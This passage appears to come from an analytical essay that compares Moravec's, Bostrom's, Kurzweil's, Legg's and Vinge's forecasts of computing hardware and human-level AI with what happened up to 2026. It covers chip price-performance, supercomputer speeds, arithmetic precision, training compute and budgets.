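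Growth in computing power per dollar has sped up again recently. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to the end of 2025, a doubling time of 1.7 years (90% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3 years). Growth was about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's newest generation of chips. Three years containing one jump are a weak basis for a long forecast. Even a doubling time of 1.7 years is longer than the 12 months that Moravec reported and the 11 months that Kurzweil needed.

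Bostrom had allowed for a slowdown. He wrote in the late 1990s that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, so nobody could use it to argue for growth after 2012. He also noted that people used the name for several trends, and suggested restating the law as growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. By that measure, the slowdown began a few years before 2012. AI Impacts later noted that a break in the price trend is one of the main ways a forecast of cheap hardware for an AI mind can fail.

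One defence of Kurzweil is that these studies cover too short a time. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* updates his graph and finds that the trend continued essentially unabated from 1900 to 2023. This is compatible with a bad forecast for 2019, because the graph covers more than fifteen powers of ten, and a computer 100 times too slow sits only slightly below the line. Making up that factor of 100 takes nearly seven doublings, or about 16 years at Epoch's rate.

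### Moravec's home computer

US consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so Moravec's $1,000 is about $2,000 in 2025. Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers, in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999. Nvidia rates it at about 1.05 × 10^14 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers, very close to Moravec's 100 million MIPS. Shops have often charged more than the list price, and the card needs a computer to run in. Doubling the cost would delay the date by about two years, the time computing power per dollar takes to double, so it would still fall before 2030.

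Going from Moravec's 500 MIPS to this card takes 17.7 doublings in 27 years, or one every 18 months. That is slower than the rate he saw in 1998 but faster than any rate Epoch measured for GPUs. At Epoch's doubling time of 2.46 years, only about eight of these doublings came after 2006. The other ten would have come between 1998 and 2006, one every ten months, which is too fast for falling prices alone to explain. Part of the gain comes from a change of measure, from instructions per second on a general-purpose processor to the peak arithmetic speed of a graphics chip.

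On general-purpose processors, Moravec's forecast is far from coming true. A desktop processor with sixteen cores, each completing four instructions per cycle at five billion cycles per second, reaches 320,000 MIPS, about 1/300 of his target. Heat stopped processors from getting much faster. In a comment under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg explained how graphics chips avoid this problem. A processor's energy use rises with the square of its clock speed, so a chip with a hundred times as many cores running at a tenth of the speed does ten times the work without using more energy. This helps only with problems that split into many small independent parts.

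Whether the graphics card meets the forecast therefore depends on the program it runs. Moravec rated Deep Blue by what its special chips did for chess, not by its much lower general-purpose speed. By the same logic, a graphics card should get its full rating for neural networks, which consist mostly of large matrix multiplications. Legg had seen a paper in which graphics cards trained large neural networks about 100 times faster than ordinary processors. Since most AI now uses neural networks, the graphics card is a reasonable test of Moravec's hardware date, though he did not foresee that home computers would meet his forecast by using graphics cards.

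Moravec's 1988 forecasts were much too cautious. He expected a machine capable of 10^13 operations per second to cost $10 million before 2010. According to Bostrom, the US government ordered a machine of that speed for $85 million, for delivery in 2000, and at the prices of the time the cost would have fallen to $10 million by about 2003. Moravec also expected $1,000 to buy 10^13 operations per second by 2030. Counting back from the RTX 5090 at Epoch's rate, and adjusting for inflation since 1988, implies that it did so by about 2016. Legg had already seen a PC with two high-end graphics cards reach about 10^13 FLOP/s in 2009, though he gave no price.

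### Kurzweil's 2019 computer

The blog Future and Cosmos calculated that $4,000 in 1999 was worth about $6,000 in 2019, and concluded that no $6,000 computer came anywhere near 20 million billion calculations per second. That is right, but the blog exaggerated the gap. It used clock speed to estimate that a $5,000 Apple computer performed 3 billion operations per second, which ignores the many operations that a modern processor and its graphics chip perform in each cycle.

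A fairer comparison uses the fastest gaming card on sale at the time. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 2080 Ti cost about $1,200 and had a peak speed of 1.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers. Five of them cost about $6,000 and had a combined peak of 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so Kurzweil's forecast was too high by a factor of 300. With 16-bit numbers, which these cards handle twice as fast, the factor is 150.

Kurzweil's high estimate for the brain doesn't excuse this error, because he also predicted the computer's speed and got it wrong. If he had used Moravec's estimate of 10^14 for the brain and kept the $4,000 budget, he would have been nearly right about 2019.

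By 2025, the same budget was worth about $7,800, enough to buy nearly four RTX 5090 cards. Together they provide 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, still 1/50 of what he predicted. Closing that gap takes another 5.6 doublings, which would last until about 2035 at the recent rate for AI chips and about 2039 at the 2006–2021 rate for GPUs. His 2005 forecast, that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second by about 2020, required roughly twice as much speed per dollar and was off by slightly more.

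Kurzweil's 2009 forecast of another billionfold gain is doing worse still. At ten months per doubling, computing power per dollar would have grown about 600,000-fold between the end of 2009 and the end of 2025. At Epoch's rate, it grew about a hundredfold. (The 2019 hardware claim is one of many predictions for that year that volunteers have graded.)

### Supercomputers

Since 1993, the TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year by their speed on LINPACK, a test that involves solving a large system of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. It is the best record for checking Bostrom's and Legg's forecasts because it uses measured speed on a real calculation instead of a manufacturer's peak figure.

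Bostrom expected the fastest machine to reach 10^14 operations per second between 2004 and 2008. In a 2005 postscript, he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14. He expected 10^17 between 2015 and 2024. China's Sunway TaihuLight, which ranked fastest in 2017, reached 9.3 × 10^16, according to *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026), and the American machine Summit passed 10^17 in June 2018. Both milestones fell within the ranges he gave.

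Supercomputer speed doubled every 15 months on average from the end of 1997 to Summit, midway between the two doubling times he had assumed, but growth slowed steadily. Speed doubled about every 13 months until Blue Gene/L, every 17 months from then until Summit, and every 23 months from Summit to the current leader. With an estimate of 10^20 for the brain's speed, his method would have given a date between about 2024 and 2037. At the latest rate, supercomputers would reach that speed only at the end of that range.

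He was too optimistic when he relied on news of a particular machine. In August 2000 he wrote that hardware was advancing somewhat faster than expected, because IBM was building a Blue Gene computer, due around 2005, that would perform more than 10^15 operations per second. The Blue Gene/L of 2005 reached about a quarter of that speed.

Legg extended the same trend from late 2009, when IBM was working on a machine of 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s due in a little over a year and discussing one of 10^18 FLOP/s for 2019. Going from the first to the second meant a fiftyfold increase in eight or nine years, or a doubling about every 18 months. He had been sceptical of Kurzweil's claim that the growth rate was growing. After compiling his own data he saw some evidence that it was, but he thought growth was unlikely to keep accelerating much longer.

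Legg predicted that the fastest supercomputer would reach 10^18 FLOP/s by 2020. The fastest that year was Japan's Fugaku, which Frontier Enterprise (2026) lists at 4.42 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so his prediction was too high by a factor of 2.3. The American supercomputer Frontier passed 10^18 FLOP/s in the first half of 2022, about 18 months later than he predicted.

His second prediction, 10^20 FLOP/s before 2030, will almost certainly fail on this test. According to TOP500 (2026), China's LineShine took the lead in June 2026 with 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The November list has the same ten machines at the top and only 27 new systems, the fewest since the list began, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). Reaching 10^20 FLOP/s would take a machine about 45 times as fast as LineShine, which at the recent pace would arrive around 2037.

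But the fastest computers are no longer on the list. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites Epoch's estimate that the two largest AI data centres together have the computing power of 2.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so the larger of the two sites exceeds 10^21, which is ten times Legg's figure and several years earlier than he forecast. This is partly because AI companies now spend far more on a single site than governments spend on a supercomputer, and partly because they use less precise arithmetic.

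### How precision changes the answer

A 64-bit number carries about sixteen significant digits, a 16-bit number about three, and a 4-bit number can take only sixteen different values. Chips work much faster on shorter numbers. The American supercomputer Lux is rated at 3.17 × 10^17 operations per second with 64-bit numbers, 2 × 10^19 with 8-bit numbers and 4 × 10^19 with 4-bit numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). It is 126 times faster with 4-bit numbers than with 64-bit numbers. LineShine, which has no graphics chips, becomes only 3.6 times faster when it mixes in less precise numbers.

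None of the forecasters said how precise an operation had to be. Moravec assumed about one byte, or 8 bits, per synapse, and Bostrom assumed about 5 bits per signal, so 64-bit arithmetic is far more precise than their brain estimates require. Neural networks also run well on numbers of 16 bits or fewer. A computer's speed at these lower precisions is therefore a more appropriate comparison with the brain than its LINPACK speed, which is measured in 64-bit arithmetic.

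Epoch's chip series makes the conversion easy, because it counts bit-operations, the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each. At the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. Dividing by the number of bits gives what each forecaster's budget would buy, if buyers could purchase a fraction of a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars:

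| Precision | Moravec's $1,000 of 1998 (target 10^14) | Kurzweil's $4,000 of 1999 (target 2 × 10^16) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1.7 × 10^14 | 7 × 10^14 |
| 8 bits | 3.4 × 10^14 | 1.4 × 10^15 |
| 4 bits | 7 × 10^14 | 2.7 × 10^15 |

Each halving of the number of bits makes a hardware date about two years earlier, which is one doubling time. Moravec's date becomes about 2024 with 16-bit numbers and a few years earlier with shorter ones, and his forecast holds at every precision. Kurzweil's prediction fails at every precision, since even with 4-bit numbers his budget bought about a seventh of the predicted speed six years after the deadline.

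Precision, the number of bits used to store each number, also affects the measured trend. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has claimed that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, a doubling time of 13 months. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), this "Huang's law" covers a narrow set of recent chips and mixes precisions from 16 bits down to 4. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit performance throughout, which gives a consistent trend but understates how fast current chips run AI programs. Gains from lower precision are limited because it can be halved only a few times before reaching one bit.

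### Predictions and outcomes

The table uses peak speed with 32-bit numbers for home computers and LINPACK speed for supercomputers. Home computer prices are adjusted for inflation. Future dates are extrapolated from the growth rates above.

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual | Speed at the predicted date | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988: 10^13 for $10 million | before 2010 | about 2003 | at least 10 times faster than forecast | about 7 too late |
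| Moravec, 1988: 10^13 for $1,000 | by 2030 | about 2016 | already 14 times faster in 2025 | about 14 too late |
| Moravec, 1998: 10^14 for $1,000 | 2020s | about 2025 | as forecast | none |
| Bostrom, 1998: 10^14, fastest supercomputer | 2004–2008 | 2005 | as forecast | none |
| Bostrom, 1998: 10^17, fastest supercomputer | 2015–2024 | 2018 | as forecast | none |
| Kurzweil, 1999: 2 × 10^16 for $4,000 | 2019 | about 2035–2039 | 300 times slower | 16–20 too early |
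| Kurzweil, 2005: 10^16 for $1,000 | about 2020 | about 2037–2042 | several hundred times slower | 17–22 too early |
| Legg, 2009: 10^18, fastest supercomputer | by 2020 | 2022 | 2.3 times slower | about 1.5 too early |
| Legg, 2009: 10^20, fastest supercomputer | before 2030 | about 2037; by 2026 for AI data centres at 16 bits | 45 times slower in 2026 | about 7 too early; at least 3 too late at 16 bits |

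## From enough hardware to working AI

A computer as fast as the brain does nothing intelligent until someone writes or trains a program for it. Vinge expected the program to come well after the hardware. Moravec, Bostrom, Kurzweil and Legg were more hopeful. Moravec pointed to the history of AI research, in which progress seemed to depend on faster machines. Bostrom and Kurzweil expected neuroscientists to work out the brain's methods in time for engineers to copy them. Legg thought machine learning would supply most of the software, with some ideas taken from the brain.

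### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

In the 1990s, many long-serving AI researchers thought human-level machines were centuries away, because fifty years of work had produced computers that barely matched insects. Moravec replied that AI had not advanced for thirty of those years because the computers used for it had not become more powerful. Computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS.

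He blamed shrinking budgets. The US government paid generously for AI after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, then lost interest, and laboratories bought cheaper machines as computing became cheaper:

| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Approximate price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million | just under 1 MIPS |
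| Early 1980s | Vax | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

The price for the 1970s comes from an earlier version of the argument, which Bostrom quotes and accepts.

By 1990 the prices of computers used for AI could hardly go lower, so each improvement in hardware finally gave AI programs more computing power. That power doubled every year, to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998. In the same years, programs began to read printed text and recognize speech, and robots drove across the country. In 1996, a theorem-proving program called EQP settled a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to resolve for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50 MIPS computer and executed about 1.5 × 10^14 instructions. A computer as powerful as Moravec's estimate for the human brain would execute them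 in a second and a half.

Moravec compared the rest of AI with chess, which attracted so much publicity that IBM, Cray, Intel and other companies lent chess programmers their best machines during the decades when other AI researchers had no such machines. Chess programs went from playing very badly in 1958 to beating the world champion in 1997. Moravec attributed this to a few good ideas, stored openings and endgames, careful tuning, and above all a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences machines could examine.

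The argument is a good answer to the pessimists. If AI programs had no more computing power in 1990 than in 1960, their poor results are little evidence of what they could do with a million times more. Bostrom used it for that limited purpose, under the heading "Why the past failure of AI is no argument against its future success". The argument is a much weaker reason to expect success, because AI may have lacked more than hardware. Chess has exact rules, and a faster machine can search further ahead, but nobody knew what a faster machine should search for to hold a conversation. The speech programs of the 1990s also needed large collections of recorded speech, which cheap processors don't provide.

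### Programs that learn

Moravec expected software to follow hardware because programs on faster computers would learn, leaving less and less of the work to programmers. A program running at 1 MIPS has to be so economical that only a person can write it. At 100 MIPS, a program can weigh its input against many hypotheses. It then has more adjustable settings than any programmer could tune, and a learning procedure sets them better.

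His evidence came from programs that people already used. At the end of the 1980s, when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, programs for reading printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and by 1998 the best ones learned everything that way. Speech recognition also shifted to learning from examples. Sphinx II, a 1992 Carnegie Mellon program, learned its word detectors from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers.

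He also argued that most of the human brain's detailed wiring must be learned from experience, because a few billion bits of genome cannot specify every link among 100 billion neurons. An insect, with about 100,000 neurons, can inherit all of its wiring.

The weak point in Moravec's argument is how far he had to extend this record. In robot vision, he found that 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow a complicated grey patch and 100 MIPS to follow a road. He expected 10,000 MIPS to let a robot find objects in clutter, because programs could already do this in about an hour at 10 MIPS. His estimate for the brain was ten thousand times higher than this last example. He was right about the direction AI would take, since today's leading systems learn nearly all their abilities from examples, but he did not say which learning procedure would work at that scale.

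### Learning rules from the brain

Bostrom tried to explain how to get from enough hardware to working AI. He dismissed projects such as CYC, an encyclopedia of common-sense facts that people had been typing in for over a decade, because they needed too much human input. He wanted a machine to learn as a child does, and thought it needed fast enough hardware, the right learning rules, a suitable initial network, and a rich supply of sights and sounds. Cameras and microphones could already provide the sights and sounds. He looked to neuroscience for the learning rules and the initial network.

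The usual way to train an artificial neural network was backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to the network's error on an example and adjusts all the connections slightly to reduce it. Bostrom argued that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, but that training time rose dramatically in larger ones. It also needed the correct answer for every output neuron, and he could not see where these answers would come from outside a few specialized tasks. He preferred learning rules closer to the brain's, such as Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together, combined with learning from reward. He thought the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules.

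Bostrom took experiments on the cortex as evidence that it needs little built-in structure. When researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, it developed sensitivity to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. The cortex also looks much the same across its regions and across species, and human brains evolved too quickly for much new inherited content. He concluded that engineers needed only a small amount of neuroscience, which is why he guessed 2012.

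Kurzweil expected a more literal copying of the brain. He argued that brain scanning, like computing, was improving exponentially, and that researchers would turn increasingly detailed scans into working models, one region at a time. The models of hearing and the cerebellum that he used to estimate the brain's computing power were early examples.

Legg was then working among neuroscientists, and he expected less from them. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he wrote that he thought researchers already had a good idea of how the brain learns from reward, and that leading experts had told him they would understand it within ten years. But he called the cortex "the really tough nut to crack", and doubted that neuroscientists would help AI researchers much with it for at least five years, even with much more detailed wiring diagrams.

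He guessed instead that machine learning would produce a substitute for the cortex within about ten years. His candidates included deep belief networks, which learn patterns layer by layer without labelled examples, and several other methods that researchers were exploring. He thought all of them would lead to what he called hierarchical temporal generative models. A generative model learns to produce data like its training data, and a temporal one does this for sequences.

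A commenter, Carl Shulman, asked how Legg could be 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive between 2018 and 2036 when other well-informed people, such as the MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. Legg answered that cognitive science seemed speculative to him and that the solid results were coming from machine learning and neuroscience. He conceded that the few people he had asked, who gave similar dates, were probably a biased sample.

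### Backpropagation after 2012

The software came from machine learning, using backpropagation, the method Bostrom had doubted. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto used it to train a network of 650,000 neurons to recognize objects in photographs. The network was at least a hundred times larger than those Bostrom thought the method could handle. Training took five to six days on two gaming graphics cards, and the network won that year's main image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

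Researchers also found a way round Bostrom's second objection. A language model learns by predicting the next word in existing text, so the text supplies the correct answers and nobody has to label the examples. This gave backpropagation almost unlimited training data, and developers have used it to train every leading language model since. Bostrom was right that training gets much more expensive as networks grow. The cost is roughly proportional to the number of connections multiplied by the amount of text, but companies have been willing to pay it.

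Neuroscience contributed much less than Bostrom and Kurzweil expected. In 2012, the year of Bostrom's guess, nobody could write down the brain's learning rules well enough to build an AI from them, and today's AI systems don't come from brain scans. Even where AI and the brain use similar methods, engineers didn't always copy the brain. For example, the kind of reinforcement learning that Legg saw in the brain is called temporal-difference learning. Machine-learning researchers developed it in the 1980s, before neuroscientists recognized it in the activity of dopamine cells in the 1990s.

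Legg's guess about the cortex came closest. Language models are generative models of sequences with many layers, and OpenAI's early ones appeared within the ten years he had given. They use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that was not on his list. Deep belief networks fell out of use once backpropagation worked well without them.

He was also right to take reinforcement learning seriously, although people had been telling him it had nothing to do with human-level AI. Developers now use it to train reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the best score on its index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Reasoning models also use more computation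 per answer, so the faster improvement is not due to reinforcement learning alone.

### Running a model and training one

The hardware dates left out training compute, and learned programs need a great deal of it. GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, is an example. Epoch AI estimates that its training used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a figure it derives from the number of chips and the length of the run and labels as low-precision. A computer that performs 10^14 operations per second, Moravec's brain estimate, would need

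2.1 × 10^25 ÷ 10^14 = 2.1 × 10^11 seconds, or about 6,650 years.

As of mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was for xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how long each run would take on the machines the forecasters had in mind and on the largest AI data centre Epoch lists, assuming every machine runs at full speed.

| Machine | Operations per second | GPT-4's training | Grok 4's training |
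|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's $1,000 computer | 10^14 | 6,650 years | 158,000 years |
| Moravec's factory computer, or Bostrom's upper bound | 10^17 | 6.7 years | 158 years |
| Legg's supercomputer for 2020 | 10^18 | 8 months | 16 years |
| Largest AI data centre, 2026 | 1.5 × 10^21 | 4 hours | 4 days |

Real training runs usually reach only 30% to 50% of a chip's peak speed, so the true times would be two to three times longer.

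Running a model is a much smaller job, and Moravec's machine is about the right size for it. Epoch AI works out the cost for GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model:

1. A language model produces text in tokens, which are about three-quarters of a word on average.
2. Each token takes about two FLOP for every active parameter. A parameter is an adjustable number in the network, and it is active if the model uses it for that token.
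3. GPT-4o probably has about 100 billion active parameters, on a deliberately high estimate, so a token takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP.
4. An answer of 500 tokens, or about 400 words, therefore takes 10^14 FLOP.

A computer at Moravec's brain estimate would do that work in one second. Ten seconds is more realistic, because chips that run language models spend most of their time waiting for data from memory and reach only about 10% of their peak speed. At that rate the machine would write about 40 words per second, much faster than a person can speak. Reading long documents or reasoning at length takes much more computation. GPT-4o is well short of human-level AI, so the computation it uses does not confirm the brain estimate.

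Human-level AI also needs enough memory. By Moravec's rule of one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, a machine that matches his estimate of the brain's speed needs 100 million megabytes. The RTX 5090, the graphics card that reached that speed in 2025, has 32,000 megabytes, about 1/3,000 as much. On the same high estimate, GPT-4o has 400 billion parameters in total, which would fill a dozen of these cards if stored at one byte each. So home computers have reached the speed Moravec forecast but not the memory, and people who want to run the largest models still rent time in a data centre.

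Moravec planned to train a system once, on a factory computer a thousand times as powerful as a robot's, and then copy it. Today's industry works in much the same way. According to Epoch AI, developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of graphics chips and need only a few dozen to run each copy, a ratio of roughly a thousand.

Training makes the brain estimate less useful as a target, because developers can trade training compute for running compute. A smaller model trained for longer can often match a larger one while needing less compute to run. A developer can also use less compute for training and have the model try each problem several times. Epoch's earlier work suggests that a tenfold increase in training compute can replace roughly a tenfold increase in running compute, though only within a few powers of ten and with considerable uncertainty. The computer speed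 needed to run a human-level AI therefore depends on how much compute its developer used for training, and on algorithms, which keep improving.

Legg's view that computing power was no longer the obstacle looks half right. The supercomputer IBM was building when he wrote, at 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, would have taken 33 years to train GPT-4. The machine he expected for 2020 would have taken about eight months, so by his forecast the hardware was nearly sufficient a few years before GPT-4 appeared. That machine would still have been too slow to train Grok 4. Legg did acknowledge that more computing power would help researchers find algorithms faster and let them use inefficient ones. Companies' spending broadly fits this view. Epoch AI found that final training runs took less than half of the R&D computing budget at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai.

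### Budgets

The step from 10^14 operations per second to training runs of 10^26 FLOP came mainly from higher spending rather than cheaper chips. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold every year since 2020, a factor of about 10,000 in all. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, while chip performance per dollar has recently improved 1.49-fold a year. The product of these rates is about 5.2, which is close to the growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, rising spending accounts for more than three-quarters of that growth. At the recent rate of chip improvement, a developer with a fixed budget would have needed about 23 years to get the same 10,000-fold increase.

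Other estimates of spending growth are lower. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.0 to 2.9. Their figure covers earlier years, when AI was still mostly a research field. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch's cost data up to July 2026, shows the cost of the most expensive run rising from under $1 million a decade ago to hundreds of millions of dollars now. That cost has risen about tenfold since GPT-4, or only a doubling every year. Growth in spending on single runs may have slowed, but the data cover only some models, and companies publish less about their training than they used to.

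Developers have spent some of the extra money on longer training runs instead of more chips. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018. It doubts that runs longer than about nine months make economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027.

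The largest companies' total budgets have grown faster than the record for a single training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. In 2025, it used about half its capacity for research and development, including training, and the other half to run models for customers. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total expenses in 2025 at about $9.7 billion and cites a report that $4.1 billion of this went on training models.

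Moravec had ruled out this kind of spending because he thought a $20 million machine would only do the work of one person. However, a company can copy a trained system any number of times and spread the cost over all its customers, and OpenAI has about a billion users. In his account of factory training, Moravec applied this copying argument to robots' programs, but he kept judging the cost of brain-scale computers one machine at a time.

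In 2000, Bostrom wrote that the arrival of superintelligence depended on how much computing power a sum such as $100 million would buy. Leading training runs in the early 2020s cost close to that. He also predicted that funding would rise steeply only once AI reached human level, because its value would then jump. Investors increased funding much earlier, because models well below human level already earned billions of dollars.

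### The software assumptions

| Author | Assumption | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | AI stalled for lack of computing power and will advance as cheap computers improve | AI advanced as computing power grew, but much of the growth came from larger budgets | Partly borne out |
| Moravec | Learned programs will replace hand-written ones | Leading systems learn nearly all of their abilities | Borne out |
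| Moravec | A large computer will train each system once, and its maker will copy the result | Standard practice, with a ratio of roughly a thousand between training and running | Borne out |
| Moravec | Nobody will use a $20 million machine for human-like AI | Single training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars | Not borne out |
| Bostrom | A few general learning rules are enough, with little built-in structure | Backpropagation and reinforcement learning produced broad abilities, though engineers supplied both | Partly borne out |
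| Bostrom | Neuroscience will supply the rules by about 2012 | Machine learning supplied them | Not borne out |
| Bostrom | Backpropagation will not scale to large networks | Developers use it to train networks with hundreds of billions of parameters | Not borne out |
| Kurzweil | Scans of the brain will supply the software by the end of the 2020s | No leading system comes from a scan | Not borne out by 2026 |
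| Legg | Computing power is no longer the obstacle, and algorithms are | New algorithms were essential, but so was far more training compute than any machine of 2009 could provide | Partly borne out |
| Legg | Machine learning will produce generative models that fill the role of the cortex by about 2019 | Language models are generative models of sequences, but come from a method he did not list and do not yet match the whole cortex | Partly borne out |
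| Legg | Reinforcement learning will be an important part of the design | Developers use it to train reasoning models | Borne out |

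## The predicted dates against events up to late 2026

By October 2026, Kurzweil's first date for human-level AI, soon after 2020, is the only one that has clearly failed. Legg's most likely year, 2025, has also passed, but his 90% range runs to 2036. Moravec's earliest date is 2028, Kurzweil's later one is the end of the 2020s, and Vinge's range ends in 2030, so much of the record will be settled in the next four years.

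The forecasters did not all predict the same thing, so one AI system could fulfill Kurzweil's forecast but not Moravec's. Moravec predicted robots that match people in perception and movement as well as thought. Kurzweil predicted a computer that passes for human in conversation, and Legg predicted a "roughly human level" general intelligence. Vinge and Bostrom predicted when greater-than-human intelligence would arrive.

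### Moravec's date in *Mind Children*

Readers have found three different AI dates in Moravec's 1988 book. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats it as a failed prediction of human-level AI by 2010. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, called this reading uncharitable and probably wrong. He took Moravec to expect AI to transform the world between 2010 and 2030, with a wide margin of error. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who once worked at OpenAI, and others take the book's date to be 2028.

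The year 2010 is Moravec's estimate of when a $10 million supercomputer would have the speed "required for a humanlike computer". He did not predict in that sentence when anyone would have the software.

The year 2028 comes from page 68, where Moravec wrote "Human equivalence in 40 years". One reader who went back to the book thought this phrase, too, referred only to the computing power of a personal computer. But the reader understood page 70 to mean that machines would surpass people in every important way within fifty years, or by about 2038. Moravec described a robot that would work alongside people by then, with reasoning "astonishingly better than a human's" and perception and movement about as good as ours.

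Two other pieces of evidence support 2028 as a date for AI. In the publisher's description of *Mind Children*, machines reach human equivalence within forty years, "not only in their capacity to reason". And in 2004, Moravec listed his past expectations for "the time of arrival of human level robotic intelligence", and for the 1988 book he gave only the year in which the hardware would become cheap enough for ordinary people. He evidently expected the software to be ready by then. So 2028 is the fairest date for the book, and using 2010 is a mistake.

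Yudkowsky has a better case when he suggests that Moravec may have revised his argument by 1998 because ten years had passed and the earlier date looked less likely. Moravec's date for a $1,000 machine stayed at about 2030, but his date for AI did move. The title of a 1995 magazine article, recorded by Elon University, gives 2040 as the year when robots become as smart as people, and in 1998 Moravec had the middle of the century in mind.

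Later admirers have therefore credited Moravec with different dates for human-level AI. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), a list drawn up for a journalist's interview, the essayist Gwern Branwen called the 1988 hardware forecast "remarkably accurate" but gave Moravec's date as roughly 2040. Dan Kagan-Kans, who profiled Moravec for New York magazine in July 2026, gave it as 2028.

The Argentine news site Infobae summarized the profile in *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026). Kagan-Kans asked Moravec, now retired in Pennsylvania and seriously ill, whether the 1988 prediction still held. Moravec answered that it was more or less on course and would not take that much longer. Kagan-Kans thought the method was crude, because the brain estimate was doubtful and computing power had grown unevenly since 1988, but he still concluded, two years before the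 predicted date of 2028, that the prediction had proved right.

### The 1998 paper

Ten years after the book, Moravec correctly predicted that cheap enough hardware would arrive in the 2020s, but he expected machines to take until about 2048 to cover all human skills. He compared those skills to a landscape slowly flooded by growing computer power. Arithmetic and rote memory were lowlands, already under water, and the water had just reached the foothills of theorem proving and chess. Locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the peaks, which he expected to be flooded within another half century.

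He ordered the landscape by what people now call Moravec's paradox. Chess and abstract reasoning are hard for people but fairly easy for computers, while recognizing a face or picking up an object is easy for a one-year-old but takes a computer an enormous number of operations. He explained that evolution has had millions of years to perfect perception and movement, while abstract thought is recent.

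AI is now highly capable at the tasks Moravec placed in the foothills, such as proving theorems. In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. AI also became good at conversation, which he placed among the peaks, sooner than his ranking suggested. Physical skills have remained difficult, as he expected, and Branwen described language models as able to "write, code, and reason well while remaining physically incompetent". Branwen's claim that robots remain confined to the factory is too strong, since driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several cities. But no robot can do the range of manual work that an untrained adult can.

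If machines gain all human skills before the 2040s, Moravec's 1998 date will have been too late. That would be unusual among these forecasters, most of whose dates can only prove too early. It would also mean that his 1998 forecast was worse than his 1988 one, even though he had ten more years of data and a more careful estimate of the brain's computing power.

### Vinge and Bostrom

Vinge was right that greater-than-human intelligence would not arrive before 2005. His later limit, 2030, is still four years away, and an AI that only equals people by then would not fulfil his prediction.

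Bostrom's date also concerns superintelligence, but his argument implies an earlier date for human-level AI, because he expected superintelligence to follow soon after it. If computer speed doubles every 18 months, a human-level AI will think eight times as fast after four and a half years, even if nobody improves its software. He called such a system, with the abilities of a human brain and much greater speed, a weak superintelligence. On this reasoning, superintelligence by 2033 requires human-level AI by about 2029, or slightly later if AI systems help to improve their successors, as he also expected.

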